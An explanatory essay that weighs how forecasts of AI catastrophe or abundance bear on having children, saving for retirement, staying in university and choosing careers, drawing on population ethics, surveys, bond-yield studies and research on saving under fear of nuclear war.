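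Some philosophers set a higher standard for having children than a life worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012, revised 2025) describes Laura Purdy's view that people should not have children unless they can ensure a decent life, including clean water, nutritious food, education and medical care. As the entry notes, this standard seems to imply that parents were wrong to have many or even most of the world's children. Anyone who adopts it because of AI should ask whether they would apply it to poor parents today.

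### The child who would not have existed

The calculation assumes that parents can do right or wrong by a child whose existence depends on their choice. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed why this is hard to explain, using what he called the non-identity problem. In one version of his example, Marie is taking a drug that would give any child she conceives now a withered arm. If she waits three months, she can have a child without the defect. Most people think she should wait. But a child conceived three months later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. If Marie doesn't wait, her child will have a withered arm but a life worth living, and that child would never have existed if she had waited.

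The same applies to a couple who have a child in 2027 instead of waiting until 2032. If AI kills that child in 2042, the child would not have been better off if the couple had waited, because they would have had a different child.

A common reply, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, is to compare outcomes without asking who is in them. On this view, Marie should wait until her drug wears off because it is better for a healthy child to exist than a different child with a defect. A couple should also wait if a later child would have a better life. But the risk from AI may not wear off as the drug does. If a catastrophe is coming in 2042, a child born in 2027 would die at 15, and one born in 2032 would die at 10. Waiting would produce a better-off child only if the world became safer in the meantime.

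Whether or not the reply succeeds, the non-identity problem does not excuse parents who knowingly create a life not worth living. That child has a complaint, because never existing would have spared them the misery. The problem therefore weakens the objection to creating a short, happy life, but not a miserable one.

Parents also differ from Marie in that they don't create the danger. The Risky Policy case in Parfit's *The Further Future* is closer to what AI companies do. In it, a community chooses an energy policy that makes people richer for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills thousands. The policy also changes who is born, so the victims owe their existence to it. Parfit holds that the risk of harming future people is an objection to a choice even though they don't exist yet. Someone who leaves a trap on their land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later.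 By this reasoning, those who built the AI would be mainly responsible for an AI catastrophe, but parents would still have to justify exposing a child to a danger they knew about.

### Whether happiness can make up for the risk of misery

Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who will certainly be miserable, but do not think anyone has a duty to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. Jan Narveson expressed the second half of it by saying that people should favour "making people happy" but be neutral about "making happy people".

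Taken strictly, this reverses the result of the calculation. If a happy life counts for nothing and a miserable one counts against having the child, a 1% chance of a life worth −80 makes the total −0.8. But every child has some chance of a miserable life, so this reading rules out all births, with or without AI.

On a more moderate view, happiness creates no duty to have a child but can still justify taking a risk. Parents may also give misery extra weight. If they count it five times as heavily as happiness, a life worth −80 counts as −400, and the limit in the main example falls from 46% to 15%. That much caution is reasonable, and it makes AI risk matter more without making it decisive for most people.

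The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, existence has disadvantages but no advantages compared with never being born, because a person who is never born avoids pain and is not deprived of pleasure.

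The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* gives several replies to Benatar. Thaddeus Metz proposes that if nobody exists, the absence of pain is "not bad" and the absence of pleasure "not good", which restores the symmetry between pain and pleasure. Elizabeth Harman objects that the absence of pain can't be good for a person who never exists, so Benatar is comparing what is good for someone with what is good in general. These replies seem strong enough to reject the claim that even a wonderful life should never have begun if it contains one pinprick. In any case, AI makes no difference to someone who agrees with Benatar, because they have already decided against children.

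His second argument is more relevant to the AI case. People remember good experiences more easily than bad ones, adapt to hardship, and usually believe they are doing better than average. Benatar concludes that they overrate their lives. If he is right, 80 points for an ordinary life is too high. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 20 instead, and the value of a life that ends at age 15 is scaled down in proportion. The limit for a dystopian life worth −80 then falls from 46% to 18%, and the limit for one worth −800 falls from 8.4% to 2.2%.

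David DeGrazia replies that the large number of people who are glad to exist is evidence that their lives are good. Harman adds that loving relationships can easily outweigh hunger and tiredness. People may well exaggerate how good their lives are, but a few known biases are not enough evidence that their lives have only a quarter of the value they think. Adapting to hard conditions can make people overrate their lives, but the contentment it brings may also be a real part of how well their lives go.

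### Imposing a risk on someone who cannot agree to it

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin raised a different objection in 1999. Breaking a man's arm to pull him out of a car that is about to explode is acceptable, even without time to ask him, because it saves him from something worse. Now suppose a millionaire drops gold cubes worth $1 million each from a jet onto people who are already comfortably off, and one cube breaks a woman's arm. The woman may be glad of the money, yet most people think the millionaire should not have done it without her consent. Shiffrin argues that having a child resembles dropping the gold, because a person who is never born does not need rescuing.

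One objection to having children is that it exposes them to harm they have not agreed to. AI makes this objection more serious by adding to the harms they might suffer. The main reply is that the objection rules out too much. Every life contains some harm, so if it is never acceptable to harm people without their consent in order to benefit them, nobody may ever have children. It would also be wrong to make children practise the piano or play sports, which can hurt and whose benefits do not save them from anything worse.

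Shiffrin herself concluded only that having children is more morally troubling than people usually recognise, and the reply does not refute that claim. The worse and more likely the possible harm, the better the parents' reasons need to be. Wanting company in old age would be a poor reason to expose someone to a serious chance of life in a surveillance state.

### Accepting the risk as the price of being born

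Rivka Weinberg's *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2016) offers a test for when having a child is acceptable, taking a position between the view that nearly all births are acceptable and the view that none are. According to Jensen's review, the test has two conditions. Parents must want to raise, love and nurture the child, and the risk they impose must be one that it would not be irrational for them to accept "as a condition of [their] own birth" in exchange for being allowed to have children under the same risk.

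Weinberg tells people to assume that they will exist, so they don't compare the risk with never being born. She thinks existence is a condition for having benefits or harms, but is neither one itself. So she would not accept a positive total in the calculation as a reason to have a child.

To apply the test to AI, prospective parents can imagine being born in 2027, facing the risks of extinction and dystopia that they estimate, and being free to have children later. Accepting those terms does not seem irrational for someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a small chance of a terrible life. People born during the Cold War grew up with a risk of nuclear war, and few of them think they should have refused such terms.

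Higher estimates are harder to judge. Weinberg thinks it is wrong to have a child who might inherit Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that usually begins in middle age. A child of someone with the faulty gene has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance by 2070 and has a child would be imposing on that child a similar chance of losing the second half of life, though without the years of illness.

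People with the Huntington's gene can often have a healthy child by testing embryos, but a couple can avoid exposing a child to AI risk only by having no children at all. Weinberg thinks very poor people may have one or two children, though not six, partly because the parent-child relationship is so valuable to the parents. By the same reasoning, people who fear AI could accept a higher risk than carriers of a disease they can avoid passing on.

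Jensen mainly criticizes Weinberg for never saying how much risk is too much, or why a 25% chance of inheriting a disease should be unacceptable when a 5% chance might not be. This is a serious weakness when the test is applied to AI, because people's estimates of the risk vary so widely. The test is more useful for stopping parents from imposing a risk they would have refused for themselves.

### What parents stand to gain and lose

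One participant in the 2023 discussion called having a child "basically a freeroll", meaning a bet with nothing to lose, because having children is great if AI creates a utopia and makes no difference if AI quickly kills everyone. Others objected that parents who expect their child to die live with far more anguish than people who fear only for themselves, and that the child's death matters to the child. The freeroll argument also leaves out dystopia, in which a parent might watch a child suffer for decades.

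If extinction were sudden, parents would not outlive their children, so the main harm to them would be dread beforehand, which can be considerable. A new parent who replied to Wise had not expected it to weigh on them so much that they badly wanted to give their daughter a good world and felt unable to ensure it. Dread can also harm children who grow up in a frightened household. Wise says little to her children about AI and tries to live as if life might be short, with more travel and more hugs.

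Many of the burdens of parenthood, such as lost sleep, time and money, also come early. If each of the first three years lowers a parent's happiness by two points and each later year raises it by one, the gains make up for the losses when the child is nine. Someone who expects the world to end in two years would have a good reason not to spend them pregnant or caring for a newborn, but someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would probably still gain more happiness than they lost.

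People can't easily predict these feelings. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) that nobody can know what being a parent is like before becoming one, and that parenthood may also change what a person values. She concludes that it is not rational to decide whether to have a child based on what one imagines parenthood would be like. Before her first child was born, one mother in the 2023 discussion assumed that having a baby would not be worth it if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she suddenly felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day.

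*Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) replies that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had, for example by asking parents who resemble them. That seems right, although parents who write on forums may not be typical, and those who regret having a child may be reluctant to say so. Paul's argument is still a reason to distrust confident predictions that fear of AI would ruin parenthood for someone, or that a baby would make the fear go away. It does not affect the argument about the child's interests, which don't depend on how parenthood feels.

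Jurkovic's loss is of a different kind, because he had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's and expects AI to change the world beyond recognition even if everyone survives. One reader replied that parents have always raised children for a world unlike their own, and put his chance of raising a family fairly normally at over 90%. She turned out to think the chance of his family dying within 20 years was far below 1%, so most of their disagreement was about AI rather than parenthood. But she also thought that anyone who puts the risk below 50% can expect to raise a child to adulthood.

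### Waiting for better information

People who are unsure could wait and see how AI develops. In *My kids won't be workers*, a writer in their 30s says they would prefer to see the effects of AGI before having children. Waiting lowers a woman's chance of having a baby, and the drop is larger at older ages. In a 2004 model by the demographer Henri Leridon, 91% of women who start trying to conceive at 30 have a baby within four years without fertility treatment, compared with 84% of those who start at 35 and 64% of those who start at 40.

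Suppose a couple think there is a 10% chance that bad news in the next five years will make them decide against having children.

| If the woman is now | Chance of a child they would still want: try now | Wait five years | Chance that waiting spares them a child they would have decided against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 82% | 76% | 9% |
| 35 | 76% | 58% | 8% |

If the couple wait at 30, their chance of having a wanted child falls by 6 percentage points, but they avoid a 9% chance of having a child they would have decided against. At 35, the figures are 18 points and 8%, so they should wait only if having a child they would have decided against is more than twice as bad as missing one they would have wanted. Freezing eggs or embryos can reduce the fall in their chance of having a wanted child, but doesn't guarantee a baby.

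For waiting to help, the news also has to be informative. People may well learn within five years how fast AI improves, but the forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 expected little evidence by 2030 that would settle whether it leads to catastrophe. One participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion had advised people in 2012 to hold off having children until humanity better understood what it could hope for. By 2023, this person still had no answer and expected superintelligence within five years.

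Others suggest waiting to have children until AI has turned out well, since a superintelligence might extend fertility and make the world safe for children. But if AI progress stalls or its benefits come slowly, people who waited could end up childless in a fairly ordinary world. Several forum participants ask people with these fears to imagine regretting that.

### Children and work on AI safety

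A few people also hesitate because they think their work could reduce the risk, and children might interfere with it. Anna Salamon and Oliver Habryka debated this on LessWrong in 2021, and the same arguments have come up since. The case against having children is that they take time and attention, and make it harder to give up an income or move abroad for an important project. The case for having them is that the wish for children is so basic that suppressing it may make people less grounded, and that parents may work harder to protect a future their children will live in.

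Wise doubts that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive. But she thinks it would damage a field if going without children became a sign of dedication, and she accepts both people who put their work first and people who don't. Mowshowitz advises people to have children, and would consider changing that advice only for a handful whose work is unusually important. Neither side offers data on what parents and non-parents in AI safety achieve, and comparing them would be difficult because the most driven researchers may be less likely to want children.

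Even if children take time from work on AI safety, the argument applies to very few people, because a nurse or an accountant does not make AI safer by remaining childless. Some participants also describe children as a long-term investment in AI research. That would be a bad reason to have a child under Weinberg's first condition, and it is also a poor plan if the danger arrives before the child leaves school.

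### What would make AI risk decisive

AI risk is the deciding factor only for someone who would otherwise want a child but doesn't because of the risk. If their reason is the child's welfare, they would have to believe either that the child is quite likely to have a life not worth living or that such a life could be extraordinarily bad.

The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study gave a combined chance of roughly 6.5% to futures in which AI, or people misusing it, pushed median well-being below 4 out of 10 by 2100. The more worried group gave about 3%. A rating of 3 does not show that a life is not worth living. Even if everyone in such a world had a life not worth living, a 6.5% chance would outweigh the other possible outcomes only if those lives were about 13 times as bad as an ordinary life is good. At 3%, they would have to be about 30 times as bad. A smaller chance would be enough for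 someone who gives misery much more weight than happiness, or who thinks ordinary lives are barely worth living.

*Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* argues for discounting all such forecasts heavily, because even carefully run trials often fail to replicate and predictions about technology are far less reliable. That is a reason not to base the decision on the difference between a 3% and a 6% risk, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, since reassuring forecasts are just as unreliable.

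The prospect of early death could also be a decisive reason not to have a child, but only for someone who expects the child to die early and thinks it wrong to start a happy life that will probably be short. A person who shares Jurkovic's forecast might reasonably believe both. Someone who accepts the median expert's 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would not expect AI to cut the child's life short.

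For parents themselves, the risk could be enough reason not to have a child if they expect disaster before the hard early years are over, or if they were already close to undecided. Their fear could also be too severe for them to give a child a calm home. In that case, it makes sense to get help with the fear before making a permanent decision, since the fear may ease even if the forecasts don't change. People who want to be parents but can't accept bringing someone new into danger could adopt or foster a child, who already faces the same future as everyone else.

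## Saving, education and career under the same uncertainty

Having a child is an all-or-nothing decision, but people can adjust their savings gradually and reconsider a career more than once. The same forecasts affect these choices, though not always in the same direction.

### How a yearly risk enters a plan

If each year brings a 2% chance of a catastrophe that makes savings useless, the chance of getting through 30 years without one is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Money that a 35-year-old saves until 65 would therefore have about a 55% chance of still being useful.

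The risk works like a lower rate of return. If $1,000 earns 4% a year above inflation, it grows to about $3,240 in 30 years. Multiplying that by the 55% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives about $1,770, the same as a 1.9% return with no risk of catastrophe.

The table shows how someone might divide $100,000 between spending now and spending in 30 years if the yearly risk never changes, they will have no other income later, and each doubling of spending improves their life by the same amount. A person certain to survive would save half.

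| Forecast | Risk per year | Chance of using the money | Amount saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% by 2100 (median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel) | 0.07% | 98% | $49,500 |
| 10% within ten years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1% | 73% | $42,000 |
| 2% a year | 2% | 55% | $35,000 |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | 12.5% | $11,000 |

The first row overstates the effect, because the panel's forecast includes catastrophes that most people would survive, and survivors would still need money.

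The last row is close to the view of Nate Soares, who thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. He has stopped paying into his retirement account, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). On these assumptions, his forecast justifies saving much less than other people do, but not saving nothing. If he is wrong, he will be as poor in old age as anyone else without savings. One person who replied to *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026) similarly argues that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%.

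### Savings in a rich future and a poor one

Elon Musk also advised people in January 2026 not to worry about retirement, but for the opposite reason: he expects abundance (Pujol 2026, *Je n'épargne pas pour ma retraite*). On the assumption used in the table, if AI makes everyone ten times as rich, an extra dollar will be worth about a tenth as much to them.

The same assumption makes saving more valuable if AI takes people's jobs and nobody replaces their income. An extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone living on a tenth of today's income. A 10% chance of that future is therefore as strong a reason to save as the certainty of a future with today's income. So a person who fears poverty should probably save more, even if they think abundance is more likely.

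*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to do the work people are now paid for. Their wealth when that happens will determine their share of the automated economy, so they compete to build it beforehand and accept lower returns to do so.

Real workers may not behave this way. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) questioned a national panel of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and December 2025. Fear of losing a job to AI rose sharply, yet more workers expected to save less in the coming year. They may have had less to spare, since many were also worried about the cost of living. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) adds that only about 10% feared for their own job, a small group to judge from.

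### What interest rates suggest investors expect

If many people expected either extinction or great wealth, they would save less and borrow more. Lenders could then charge more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use a standard equation to show by how much:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

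Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth of spending per person. The term *ρ* measures how strongly people prefer to have things now, including the chance that they will not be alive later, and *σ* measures how willing they are to move spending between years. If *ρ* is 1%, *σ* is 1 and growth is 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raises growth to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 1% but extinction becomes 2% likely each year, *ρ* rises to 3% and the interest rate to 4%.

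The part about growth fits past data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher long-term real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth, although the records cover only a few decades. In an earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it.

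Rates have risen since then. The real yield on 30-year American government bonds averaged 2.58% in December 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*) and was about 2.95% on 24 September 2026 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The ten-year real yield rose from 2.18% in June (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*) to 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

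Some of the rise in interest rates may have little to do with beliefs about the distant future. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin said that efforts to control inflation had caused much of the rise since the pandemic, and that heavy borrowing to build data centres was probably raising rates already. He thought rates were still far too low for investors to be expecting 30% growth within the next few decades.

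Today's interest rates are much better evidence against a near-certain upheaval than against a modest risk. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years should add about 7 percentage points to the ten-year rate, which is actually under 3%. But a 10% chance within 30 years works out to about 0.35% a year and should raise the 30-year rate by the same amount in percentage points. That rate rose by about as much between December 2025 and September 2026, so the effect would be impossible to separate from other influences.

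The possibility of a dystopia makes interest rates even harder to interpret, because people who expect to be poorer have a reason to save more, which lowers rates. If some investors feared mass poverty while others expected abundance, their effects on rates could offset each other and leave rates looking ordinary.

### Bond yields around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how investors react to major AI model releases. The 2026 version covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released such a model. If the releases made investors expect faster growth or extinction, bond yields should have risen. Instead, yields on some long-term American government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

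Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates to see whether this was chance. The falls were larger than chance would usually produce over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, but over 30 days on either side, the result was no longer significant once they allowed for having tested many bonds. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner, so investors seem to have been reacting to AI.

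It is much less clear what investors concluded. In the simplest model, each release lowered either the growth they expected by 0.049 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have to have started with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also consider the model's assumptions restrictive and discuss several alternatives.

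*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) offers one explanation. In its model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares. Others expect to lose out and buy safe bonds, which pushes the safe interest rate down almost to zero. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung and Paron) suggests instead that growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. That explanation has less support, because the cost of insuring against a US government default hardly moved around the releases.

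If Maresca is right, falling yields suggest that investors expect abundance for some people and insecurity for the rest, so low interest rates are poor evidence that life will continue as normal.

### Bets that nobody can collect

An investor who expects AI to cause human extinction can profit from betting against bonds only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the gains. The investor could instead borrow money and spend it now, but banks limit how much people can borrow without collateral, and an investor who turned out to be wrong would be left with the debt. Even people who are very worried about AI may therefore do little that affects interest rates.

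Chow and colleagues thought that anyone who expected transformative AI soon could gain by borrowing cheaply or by betting that rates would rise. This argument is more convincing if AI brings abundance than if it causes extinction, because the investor would be alive to spend the profit, though money would matter less by then. Low rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth than that they don't expect extinction.

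Chow and colleagues also list cases in which growth would not raise interest rates. For example, AI might create new goods that people want so much that money stays valuable however rich they become. If these included treatments that extended life to 150, people would have a reason to save more, whether to buy the treatments or to live on a pension for 80 years.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

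The economist Joel Slemrod argued in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) that a greater threat of nuclear war shortens the future people plan for, so they save less and spend more now. He tested this on American saving since 1945, using measures of the threat such as the Doomsday Clock, on which a group of scientists shows how close they think the world is to disaster.

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. It found that the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower with a 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod) found, using telephone surveys from 1990, that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for differences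 in income, background and psychology.

It is impressive that three kinds of data agree, but the effect across countries is suspiciously large. In a comparison of 19 countries, it is easy to mistake some other national difference for the effect of fear. Slemrod wrote in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982) that his early tests were not conclusive. Unlike AI, nuclear war also didn't raise the prospect of abundance or of machines taking people's jobs, so the studies are evidence only about how fear of extinction or ruin might affect saving.

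### Leaving university and changing work

A degree is also a form of saving, since students give up money and time now for higher pay later. Suppose a four-year degree raises pay for the following 40 years. With a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the student would get about 25 of those years on average, and many degrees would still be worth having. If AI automated the profession ten years after graduation, the student would get at most ten years of higher pay, so for most students automation is the bigger threat.

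Some students have left university because of AI. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for fear of not living to graduate, and had gone to work for the Center for AI Safety. Jurkovic, who mourned the family life he expected to lose because of AI, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate a person's career, each year at university shortens that career by a year. Leaving makes sense for someone who has a good job offer and expects automation soon, but less so for a student with no offer, who would enter the job market without a degree just as jobs might be getting harder to find.

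Others have changed much more than their work. *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), 虎嗅网's Chinese republication of a Business Insider report, describes a safety researcher under the name Henry who sees a roughly 50% chance that AI will soon threaten humanity's survival. He gives a third of his income to AI safety groups, has given up dating and has planned a shelter against engineered diseases for under $10,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says he has less money each year than the year before. These cases come from a small community and don't show how common such choices are.

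Henry's shelter would cost him little if he never needed it, but giving up relationships would be a large loss in every future he survives. A plan that works tolerably in every outcome avoids such losses. It might include some savings, skills that are useful in several jobs, and few debts that he could repay only if one profession lasted for decades. It would also leave room for things worth doing soon anyway, such as a long trip with ageing parents. Someone whose wages are at risk from AI could hold part of their savings in a broad range of shares, which might rise if companies profit from replacing workers, though they could also crash.

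### The case for changing little

Most people already live with risks as large as those in many AI forecasts. An American has about a 1% chance of dying in a car crash and a 14% chance of dying of cancer, yet few stop saving for retirement because of either. At the median expert's estimate, the risk of catastrophe barely changes how much to save. Forecasts are also unreliable, and saving too little is the worse mistake. Someone who spends everything and survives may be poor for 30 years, while someone who saves and then dies in a catastrophe has missed some holidays and meals out.

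For saving, this case is convincing unless a person's estimate of the risk is very high. It is weaker for education and work, because AI could make a career plan fail without killing anyone. A conventional plan assumes that the next 40 years of work will resemble the last 40, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Slow adoption may give people time to adjust, but that only helps those who are able to change course. A 60-year-old with a secure pension may not need to change anything, but an 18-year-old about to borrow for seven years of training in a single profession should at least work out whether they could repay the loan if that profession shrank by half.
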